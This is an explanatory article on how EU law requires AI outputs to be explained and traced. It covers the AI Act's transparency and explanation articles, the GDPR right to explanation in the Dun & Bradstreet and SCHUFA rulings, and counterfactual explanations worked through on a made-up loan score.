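# Explaining and tracing AI outputs to regulators and the public

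## What explaining and tracing an AI output mean in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply at different times. The Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, which covers hiring, education, credit, law enforcement, migration and several other fields. Others are high-risk because they belong to products, such as medical devices, lifts or toys, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

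Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A company that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, the bank that uses the software is a deployer, and the loan applicant is what the Act calls an affected person.

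Several provisions of the Act depend on somebody being able to explain an output or trace it to its source. Article 3 defines terms such as provider, deployer and instructions for use, but not explanation, explainability or traceability. Computer science has no definitions that could readily be used instead. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared the Act, then still a proposal, with explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making model outputs understandable. They found fundamental differences over what transparency and explainability are, so an engineer and a lawyer can agree that a system must be explainable but mean different things by it.

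### The basic terms, with a loan as the example

An explanation is information that lets a given audience understand how or why a system produced an output. The definition includes the audience because code that explains a loan refusal to an engineer may not explain it to the applicant. Explainability is the property of a system that makes such explanations possible. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, model version, settings and people led to an output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did.

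A made-up loan score makes the differences easier to see:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands + 10 × years at current address − 80 × missed payments

The bank approves anyone with 360 points or more. One applicant has an income of 30 thousand, has lived at her address for 2 years and has missed 1 payment. Her score is 300 + 60 + 20 − 80 = 300, so the bank refuses her. (A formula that an employee wrote by hand would probably not be an AI system in the legal sense, since the Act's definition turns on a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Suppose, then, that software worked out the weights from records of past loans.)

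The formula and the threshold together explain the whole model. A missed payment lowers any applicant's score by as much as 40 thousand of income, or 8 years at one address, raises it. An explanation of one output starts from one person's numbers. This applicant fell 60 points short of the threshold. Without the missed payment, she would have had 380 points. She would also have reached the threshold of 360 with an income of 60 thousand, or if she had lived at her address for 8 years.

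An explanation of one output can reveal very little about the model. Suppose the bank tells her only that it would have approved her without the missed payment. That is true under the formula, but it would also be true if the bank used a much cruder rule and refused everyone with a missed payment, whatever they earned. The difference matters to her because an income of 60 thousand would get her the loan under the formula despite the missed payment, while no income would be enough under the cruder rule.

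The cause of a decision is also different from its justification. The bank refused her because her income and her address added 80 points, the missed payment took 80 away, and the total stayed below the threshold. A justification is an argument that the bank was right to decide this way, for instance that people who have missed payments default more often and that the law allows a lender to take this into account. Someone can know the exact cause and still lack a justification. For example, giving 10 points for each year at an address disadvantages anyone who has moved recently, and correct arithmetic does not show that a bank ought to count years at an address.

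Conversely, the bank could give the applicant a good reason for refusing the loan that does not explain what the model did. It could write that she had asked for too much on her income, but the size of the loan is not one of the model's inputs, so it cannot have caused the refusal. Anyone with the formula could quickly check this. Many models are too complicated for such a check, and their users rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. The recipient then has to trust that the method describes the model accurately.

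*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan example to show that even a true explanation can mislead. The paper treats a model as a decision function, which takes a person's data and returns a number that the bank compares with a threshold. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account applies for a loan. The bank refuses and gives her a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ to change the output. In her case, she would get the loan if she had $14,000 in the account. She works out that if she raised her income to $55,000, she could save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

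The applicant's plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would do no harm and that being two years older would make no difference, but the bank told her neither. If the boundary between approval and refusal is irregular enough, either assumption can be wrong even though the bank's statement was correct on the day. This cannot happen with the made-up formula above, because more income always adds points and two more years at the same address add another 20. But Günther and colleagues stress that the applicant cannot tell from the explanation which sort of model her bank has. They want whoever provides the explanation to state upfront how far the advice holds, for example which other changes in her circumstances would undo it.

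Traceability helps find errors that no explanation of the model will reveal. Suppose the missed payment in the applicant's file belongs to another customer with the same name. The explanation that the missed payment cost her 80 points is faithful, because the model did subtract 80. The refusal is still wrong, because the right data would have given her 380 points. To find the mistake, somebody has to trace the "1" in the calculation back to the file it came from. If she disputes the refusal a year later, the bank also needs to know which version of the formula it used and who set the threshold at 360.

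Good records are not enough to explain an output, though. A bank with a complete archive could rerun a model it can't interpret on her data, get 300 every time, and still not know why.

### Recital 27 and the 2019 guidelines

The Act comes closest to defining traceability and explainability in *Recital 27*, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede its articles. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU regulation, but recitals impose no duties of their own. Under *Recital 27*, transparency means that people develop and use AI systems "in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability". The same sentence also covers telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, telling deployers what the system can and cannot do, and telling affected people what their rights are. The recital does not specify how much traceability or explainability is "appropriate".

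The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body appointed by the European Commission, wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). According to the Commission's page for the guidelines, the group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Transparency is one of the guidelines' seven requirements. The others cover human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

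The group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. In the passage on traceability, reproduced in PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, the group said developers should document the datasets, the gathering and labelling of the data, the algorithms and the system's decisions "to the best possible standard". This documentation was meant to make it possible to find out why a decision was wrong, which could help prevent further errors. The group added that traceability makes auditing and explaining easier.

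In the Commission's short account, explainability covers both AI systems and their decisions, so the experts meant it to apply to the whole model as well as to individual outputs. Explanations should also come "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned", so one text will rarely suit both a regulator and a loan applicant. Communication is the simplest of the three. People should know that they are interacting with an AI system and be told about its capabilities and limitations.

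Recital 27 keeps the terms "traceability" and "explainability". It drops the word "communication" but keeps its content and adds the rights of affected persons. The more important change is that the standard is now "appropriate" instead of "best possible". A provider with thin records will find it much easier to argue that they were appropriate than that they were the best possible.

Neither version is enforceable. The recital describes the group's principles as "non-binding". Under the Act, they serve mainly as a basis for codes of conduct, and designers should apply them "when possible". The group also turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist, which it presented in July 2020 after a pilot phase. An applicant whose bank refuses to explain its decision would need to rely on an article of the Act instead.

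### Who owes what to whom

The articles distribute the work as follows.

| From and to | What they must provide | What it concerns | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider to deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use | Mainly the system as a whole | Article 13 |
| Provider to authority | On a reasoned request, documents that show conformity, and any logs the provider controls | The system as a whole, and single events in the logs | Article 21 |
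| Deployer to affected person | Notice that a high-risk system is in use, and an explanation of the decision | One decision | Articles 26(11) and 86 |
| Provider and deployer to the public | Notice of contact with an AI system, and disclosure of certain synthetic content | Only the fact that AI is involved | Article 50 |

Explanation starts with Article 13, because a bank that bought its scoring software can pass on only the information it received or can work out for itself. The text quoted here, from the European Commission's *Article 13* page, includes the July 2026 amendments. Paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Paragraph 3 lists what the instructions for use must contain, including two items on explanation that are required only "where applicable". Point (b)(iv) covers the system's "technical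 capabilities and characteristics" that allow it "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Point (b)(vii) covers "information to enable deployers to interpret the output" and use it appropriately.

The separate points suggest that the legislators knew interpreting an output is different from explaining it. To interpret a score of 300, the bank employee needs to know that the threshold is 360, how often people with 300 points fail to repay, and for which groups the score is less reliable. To explain it, she needs the 60, the 20 and the minus 80, which she may not have even if she can interpret the score.

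If a provider's system computes no reasons, the provider can argue that point (iv) does not apply because there is no such capability to describe. Paragraph 1 still applies, but a well-documented scale might satisfy it. *Recital 72* suggests a stricter reading, although a recital cannot add a duty that the article lacks. It aims to address the opacity and complexity of certain systems, and under it deployers should be able to understand how the system works, which is more than reading its output correctly.

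Paragraph 1 ties the required degree of transparency to the obligations of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. But the deployer's duty to explain a decision to an affected person is in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. On the wording alone, a provider could supply everything a deployer needs for Section 3, and the deployer could still have little to tell the affected person.

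The remaining items in the instructions are more routine, though several would matter to the refused applicant. They include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that may lower that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 13 covers traceability by requiring the provider to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs, which are automatic records of events while the system runs. The annotated *Article 13* also defines a body that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name as a provider, so a bank that builds its own score is both provider and deployer.

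*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider that receives a reasoned request from an authority to hand over whatever is needed to show that its high-risk system meets the requirements, in a language the authority can easily understand. The provider must also give access to the logs, to the extent that it controls them, but a scoring system's logs may well be on the bank's servers. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities under Article 26(12), which the law firm activeMind.legal reprints. An authority that wants to reconstruct one refusal may therefore have to approach two companies.

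Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Recital 93, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before a high-risk system comes into use at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 86 gives affected people the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

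The Act's duties towards the general public are the most limited. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 50, providers must design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and AI-generated texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. A reader who sees such a label learns that a machine produced the text, but Article 50 does not require anyone to explain why it produced that particular text.

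Which of these audiences matters most is disputed. Söderlund, in a doctoral thesis on AI transparency in the AI Act and two other EU laws, argues that transparency towards individuals remains relevant but that the crucial thing is effective transparency towards oversight bodies. The loan example gives her argument a good deal of support. The refused applicant sees only one file, so she can't find out whether the points for years at an address shut out recent arrivals as a group. An authority with the formula and ten thousand records can check this, but it is most unlikely to notice that a missed payment in one of those records belongs to somebody else. The applicant would spot that at once if the bank told her the missed payment had counted against her.

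### When the duties apply

Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 21 and 26. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include the loan score, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

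The duties were delayed mainly because the harmonised standards were late. A company that follows these European technical standards is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Without them, according to the law firm Cooley, companies were unsure how to demonstrate compliance. The Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and Council both rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

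Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Chapter III (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and Article 50 is in Chapter IV. Only providers of generative systems already on the market before that day got more time, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks. Article 86 is also outside Chapter III, but it concerns high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems have been postponed until December 2027.

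The Act treats older systems much more leniently. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Private companies have no such deadline, and Cuatrecasas reads the exemption as covering a whole type and model, so once one unit is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling the same design. A bank could buy a scoring system in November 2027, or on that reading another copy in 2029, and run it for years without Article 13 ever applying. The EU's older data-protection law would still apply to the bank's decisions about customers.

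## A refused phone contract: what EU courts require in an explanation

That older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies whether or not a company uses AI. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process somebody's personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

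Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a controller whether it makes such decisions about them. "At least in those cases", the controller must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, not in either article, and for years lawyers disagreed over whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22).

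### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer known in the case only as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells credit assessments, had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough for that amount.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B in October 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could understand from this how D&B had arrived at the score.

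That judgment became final, but D&B provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to enforce it because it thought D&B had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide what D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum information required. The loan score from the previous section, 300 + 2 × income in thousands + 10 × years at current address − 80 × missed payments, illustrates each item in practice.

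| What the expert wanted D&B to provide | Counterpart in the loan example |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Income of 30 thousand, 2 years at the address, 1 missed payment |
| The mathematical formula for the score | The formula with its three weights |
| The value CK received for each factor | 60, 20 and −80 |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | None, since any extra income adds points |
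| A list of scores from the six months before and after hers, under the same rule | Scores of other applicants from that year |

The list of scores was meant to let CK check the rest of the information. She could apply the formula she had received to other people's data and see whether it reproduced their scores. If it didn't, D&B had given her the wrong formula.

The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. D&B had sent CK information, including a score, that showed her credit standing as very good. Yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The two can't describe the same calculation, so the explanation she received probably didn't reflect the one behind the refusal. The court worried that the right of access would be useless if a company could send false information and the recipient couldn't tell.

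In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice how much an explanation must contain, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens if it includes trade secrets. In this procedure, called a preliminary ruling, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court then decides the case. The Court put the questions on hold that December because it was about to rule in another case about a credit score.

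### When a score is already a decision

The other case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, SCHUFA had sent a bank a score of about 86% for the claimant and classed her risk as "clearly increased to high". She asked SCHUFA how the score was produced and found its several replies inadequate. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse considered them sufficient and declined to act. She challenged that decision in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

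The difficulty was that SCHUFA had calculated the score but the bank had refused the loan. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation under Article 15(1)(h), and the bank would owe one that it might be unable to give because it had not calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. According to slides by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024), the Court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, leaving affected people with a gap in their legal protection, including the loss of their right to information about the logic. The Court also relied on the fact that banks refuse applicants with a poor score in nearly all cases. As a result, the think tank cep notes in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen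 für das Scoring*, scoring of this kind is prohibited in principle and lawful only within narrow limits.

This puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works. Under the AI Act, the bank must give the explanation, and it depends on its supplier for the content. But under the 2023 ruling, SCHUFA's duty depends on how the bank uses the score, which a refused customer can rarely observe. Much of the later German litigation is about this point.

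The ruling did not say what an explanation must contain, so the Vienna court told the Court of Justice in January 2024 that it still needed answers.

### What "meaningful information" means

The Court of Justice began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h). The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to significant information. The English word "meaningful" can mean both understandable and worth having. The Court treated all these senses as complementary, so the information must satisfy each of them. It read "logic" just as broadly, drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, which use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". On the wording alone, a company must therefore provide all relevant information about how it used personal data to reach a result.

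However, Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. All the relevant information about a model with hundreds of inputs will not be concise. The Court considered the information's purpose to decide what to include.

The Court answered, in paragraphs 55 and 56, that people need the information mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22, above all to give their point of view and to contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it. In paragraph 57 it concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person, so a general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough.

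Paragraph 58 adds that the company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so the company cannot give plausible reasons that the model never used, such as the size of the loan in the earlier example.

In paragraph 59, the Court also held that a company does not meet its duty by merely sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This rejects part of the Vienna expert's approach, though perhaps less of it than it seems, since the Court did not forbid companies to disclose a formula. The loan score's formula might work quite well as an explanation, because it has three weights and most applicants could follow it with a sentence or two of help.

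Paragraph 61 rejects the opposite excuse, that the model is too complicated for anyone to explain. The company must enable the person to understand which of her data it used and how, even if the operations are complex. A bank that can't interpret its own model would be in breach. The Court did not prescribe a technical method, so the bank has to find one that works or choose a model it can explain.

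CK got less help with verification than the Vienna court had hoped for. Paragraph 63 separates the data from the logic. To check whether the data about her are correct, she can use the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1). That would help the loan applicant whose file contains a namesake's missed payment, but not somebody who suspects that the company has described the wrong calculation.

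The Court gave CK two remedies for the contradiction in her file. If D&B had never sent her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand it as her personal data. If that profile differed from the score D&B had shown her, D&B had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. But the Court did not give her a right to the list of other people's scores, so she would still have to take D&B's second explanation largely on trust unless an authority or a court examined the evidence for her. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, ask whether the ruling improves transparency, and on this point their doubt seems justified.

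### What would have changed the result

The Court came closest to practical advice in paragraph 62. It said that, for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different personal data "would have led to a different result", which is a counterfactual explanation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such explanations for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that gives the desired output. It solves

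min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is a candidate set of changed data, f is the model and y′ is the output she wants. The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′. The distance d measures how much x′ differs from x. λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance. In practice, the programmer starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and repeats the search with a larger λ until the output is close enough to y′.

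For the loan applicant, x is an income of 30 thousand, 2 years at the address and 1 missed payment. The model gives 300 and the target y′ is 360. To put changes in income and years on a common scale, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the median absolute deviation of that input, the typical gap between a person's value and the median value. Suppose this deviation is 10 thousand for income and 3 years for time at the address.

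The search first varies only the years. With λ at 0.001, it settles on about 4.3 extra years, for a score of 343. It stops short because further years would increase the distance by more than they reduce the penalty. With λ at 0.01, it reaches 5.8 extra years and a score of 358, and with λ at 0.1, almost 6 years and 359.8. Rounded up, the answer is 6 more years, or 8 in total.

More than half of the bank's customers have probably never missed a payment. If so, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero, the formula divides by zero, and someone has to choose a scale by hand, say 1. A search that treats missed payments as a continuous number would then propose 0.25 of a missed payment, because that gives exactly the target score of 360. The programmer has to restrict the search to whole numbers and stop penalising scores above the target, because 380 is as good as 360 for someone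 who wants a loan.

With these repairs, the main candidates are:

| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 380 | 1 |
| 8 years at the address instead of 2 | 360 | 2 |
| 6 years at the address and an income of 40 thousand | 360 | 2.33 |
| An income of 60 thousand | 360 | 3 |

Each of these would have been enough. The mixed option is never the closest, because the distance is the sum of the changes, and changing only the input that gives the most points per unit of distance gains the needed points over the shortest distance. Explanations from this method therefore tend to mention few inputs, which makes them easy to read.

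But the ranking depends heavily on the scale. If the typical gap in income were 20 thousand instead of 10, an income of 60 thousand would be at distance 1.5 and would come before the 8 years, even with the same model and applicant. A bank that reports only the closest counterfactual can therefore influence what its customers are told by choosing the scale, without saying anything false. With irregular models, small changes in the data or the search can also produce a different counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, which reduces the problem, but the bank still chooses which ones.

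The options also have different uses. The closest counterfactual is worthless as advice, because the applicant can't undo a missed payment, but it is very useful for contesting the decision if she knows she never missed one. The income of 60 thousand gives her something to aim for. In CK's case, the expert named date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data involved. CK couldn't act on a counterfactual about her age, but she could argue that a phone company should not refuse her because of it.

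One counterfactual probably would not satisfy the Court's other requirements. Under paragraph 61, the person must understand which of her data the company used, and a single counterfactual can leave out most of that data. In paragraph 62, the Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could", among other things, find this kind of information sufficient. Listing all the inputs with several counterfactuals would be a much safer way to comply than giving a single sentence about the nearest counterfactual.

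### What a company can keep secret

D&B's main defence had been trade secrecy. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A formula that predicts who will pay can easily meet this definition. Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a business or trade secret.

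Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The Court of Justice concluded from this that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information in question to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much of it the person gets to see.

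So the company can object, but it no longer decides whether its objection is valid. The Court also held that the Austrian rule was incompatible with Article 15(1)(h), because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of a balancing that must be done case by case.

This procedure also partly makes up for CK's inability to check D&B's explanation. An authority can demand all the information it needs under Article 58 of the GDPR, and its staff have a duty of secrecy, so D&B could show them the formula and the other customers' scores without publishing either. CK would have to rely on their review. The Vienna court had asked what minimum she should receive if she sees less than the judge, and had suggested a list that included the inputs and their influence on the rating. The Court of Justice did not adopt such a list.

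Counterfactuals make the conflict less severe because a company can state them without disclosing its formula, but they still reveal part of it. A competitor that knows the score is a weighted sum can use two of the counterfactuals above, an income of 60 thousand or 8 years at the address, to work out that one year counts as much as 5 thousand of income. With enough refused customers to compare, it could reconstruct most of the formula. This is easy with three inputs and much harder with several hundred.

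### SCHUFA in the German courts

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, had ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its formula and weights secret. After the two European rulings, lower German courts disagreed about how much of that decision still applied.

LG Bayreuth (2025), a judgment of the Bayreuth regional court, went furthest for consumers. It required a credit bureau to explain which inputs affected the score, how, and with what weight, and the bureau could not withhold this as a trade secret. Other courts stopped the claims at an earlier stage. *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025) held that producing a score and passing it on is not an automated decision unless the recipient relies on it exclusively or decisively, without drawing on further information. *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung*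 (2025) required the consumer to prove that the score influenced the refusal, and held that a refusal without a documented score did not prove this.

A few weeks before the Federal Court ruled, the law professor Ruth Janal sharply criticised this case law in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026). She described the attitude of most German civil courts as "business as usual". In her view, they had found new arguments for their old position instead of reconsidering it, and so failed in their duty to make EU law effective. Her title, roughly "the principle of ineffectiveness", plays on the EU principle of effectiveness. She suggested that judges look at France, where private bureaus may not collect data on consumers.

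SCHUFA argued that it only supplies a non-binding probability and that the bank makes the decision, as Beata Hubrig summarises it in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a critical guest commentary for the news site netzpolitik.org. SCHUFA also argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm.

The first argument is plausible when a bank looks at the score but decides on salary, savings and its own experience with the customer, because a full explanation of the score would then explain little of the refusal. But the 2023 ruling had already limited the argument to cases where the score is not decisive. If a court then asks the consumer to prove how the bank made its decision, SCHUFA wins nearly every time, whatever the bank actually did. Janal's criticism that this is ineffective seems fair for courts that require such proof.

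Four cases reached the Federal Court from Dresden. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with the stored data and a table of the scores it had given to companies over the past twelve months. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the tables contained the date, name and value of each score, the probability of fulfilment, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or the length of the credit history. The tables did not settle how much each type of data had counted, and the parties still disputed this in court. On 7 October 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell the claimants more.

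The Federal Court set the four judgments aside on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) and sent the cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA had won all its appeals and celebrated in a press release, but the court's reasons are much less favourable to it than the result.

The Federal Court agreed with SCHUFA that it need not explain every score it produces. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the duty arises only if a score was decisive for a decision with significant consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract. The consumer has to prove this, but the judges made the proof fairly easy. If she shows that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards, the courts will presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" and considers it the progressive part of the judgments, since consumers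 no longer need internal documents from the bank.

Rijo reports from the written reasons that the judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers. This supports much of Janal's criticism, and it comes from the court above the ones she criticised.

SCHUFA lost its general argument for secrecy. If the duty to explain applies, it can't refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. It must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. The Federal Court also found that the 2023 letters would not be enough, although they already gave a rating for each type. In the loan example, the applicant needs to know not only that her payment history was bad and her income acceptable, but also that the payment history counted for more.

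This is a different kind of explanation from the one in paragraph 62 of the Austrian case. She can learn from weights which factors mattered most, but she needs a counterfactual to learn what would have been enough to get the contract. Neither can replace the other, so someone who knows that payment history counts most still can't tell whether an income of 60 thousand would have made up for it.

Weights for types of data may also be rather coarse. According to Blasek (2025), SCHUFA's traditional scoring uses more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, so a few types of data can cover many criteria. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, but the four cases concern the old one.

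SCHUFA also calculates a base score, a percentage meant only for consumers themselves. The Federal Court questioned whether the right to an explanation covers this score, because no bank bases a decision on it. That is consistent with the 2023 ruling, but it leaves consumers in an awkward position similar to CK's. The score they receive is not the one companies use, and they may have no right to learn how SCHUFA calculated it.

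Hubrig's main objection is that people learn how the score works only after they have lost the loan or the flat. In her view, the Federal Court has reduced a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage. SCHUFA can reasonably reply, based on the Court of Justice's reasoning, that the explanation is mainly meant to help people contest a decision, and before a refusal there is no decision to contest. But Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least" for automated decisions, which leaves room for a wider duty. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, believes people can ask about the logic of any profiling, although Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer note that this is disputed.

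The Dresden court now has to examine each score separately and decide how detailed the explanations must be. The claimants have to reword two parts of their requests that the Federal Court found too vague. More than three years after SCHUFA's letters, no claimant has won a final order for the explanation they requested.

Future claims may also rely on German legislation. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which covers scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. The government had proposed a section 37a before, but that bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. Blasek lists the bill's requirements, which include explaining in clear and simple language the data used, the weights of the most influential criteria, and what the score means.

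## The right to explanation in Article 86 and the questions sent from Sofia

The GDPR right that CK and the SCHUFA claimants relied on may not help an applicant if a bank employee weighed the score against other information before refusing the loan. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers such decisions, but it applies only to certain uses of AI, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it applies yet. A court in Sofia has nevertheless sent the Court of Justice two sets of questions about it.

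### The wording

The *Article 86* page of the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's information site for the Act, gives the article's text as it stood on 27 July 2026. "Any affected person" has the right to an explanation. The Act doesn't define this term, so it is unclear whether it includes companies.

The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, predicts that courts will read this condition like the almost identical one in Article 22 of the GDPR. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because Article 86 requires only that "they consider" it harmful, a refused loan applicant can ask for an explanation without first proving that the bank violated a right.

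Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. The remaining fields are biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within these fields. For example, it covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance. Article 86 does not apply to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products, such as medical devices.

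Article 86 applies only if the deployer took the decision. A bank that runs the scoring software itself meets this condition. If a credit bureau runs the model and sends the bank only a score, the bureau appears to be the deployer but the bank takes the decision, so each could refer the applicant to the other. The Court of Justice resolved a similar problem under the GDPR by treating SCHUFA's score as a decision. But that ruling covers only decisive scores, and people need Article 86 most when the score was not decisive.

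The deployer must also have decided "on the basis of the output". AlgoSoc infers that this includes systems that merely advise, because the deployer has a duty to explain the system's role. It is unclear how minor the advice can be. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and so does BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the umbrella group of European consumer organisations. Article 86 doesn't contain the word. If an employee gives the score about as much weight as the salary, the outcome could depend on whether the decision must be based "mainly" on the output.

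If all these conditions hold, the deployer owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose the employee saw the applicant's score of 300, looked at her savings and refused the loan. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to tell the applicant that software produced the score, that the threshold was 360 and that the employee could have approved the loan anyway. The main elements of the decision would include her low savings, which a description of the model alone would omit because the model never used them.

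It is less clear whether the bank must also break the 300 down into 60, 20 and −80. The bank could argue that a score below the threshold is the main element and the rest is detail. BEUC argues that the standard from the CK ruling applies to Article 86 too, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and because the Court derived its standard from the purpose of the right. Deployers would then have to disclose which data they used and how the data led to the outcome.

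The argument from purpose is stronger than the argument from wording. The wording differs more than BEUC admits, since Article 86 refers to "main elements" and the GDPR to "the logic involved". But under Recital 171 the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant who learns only that she scored 300 will not discover that her file wrongly includes a namesake's missed payment.

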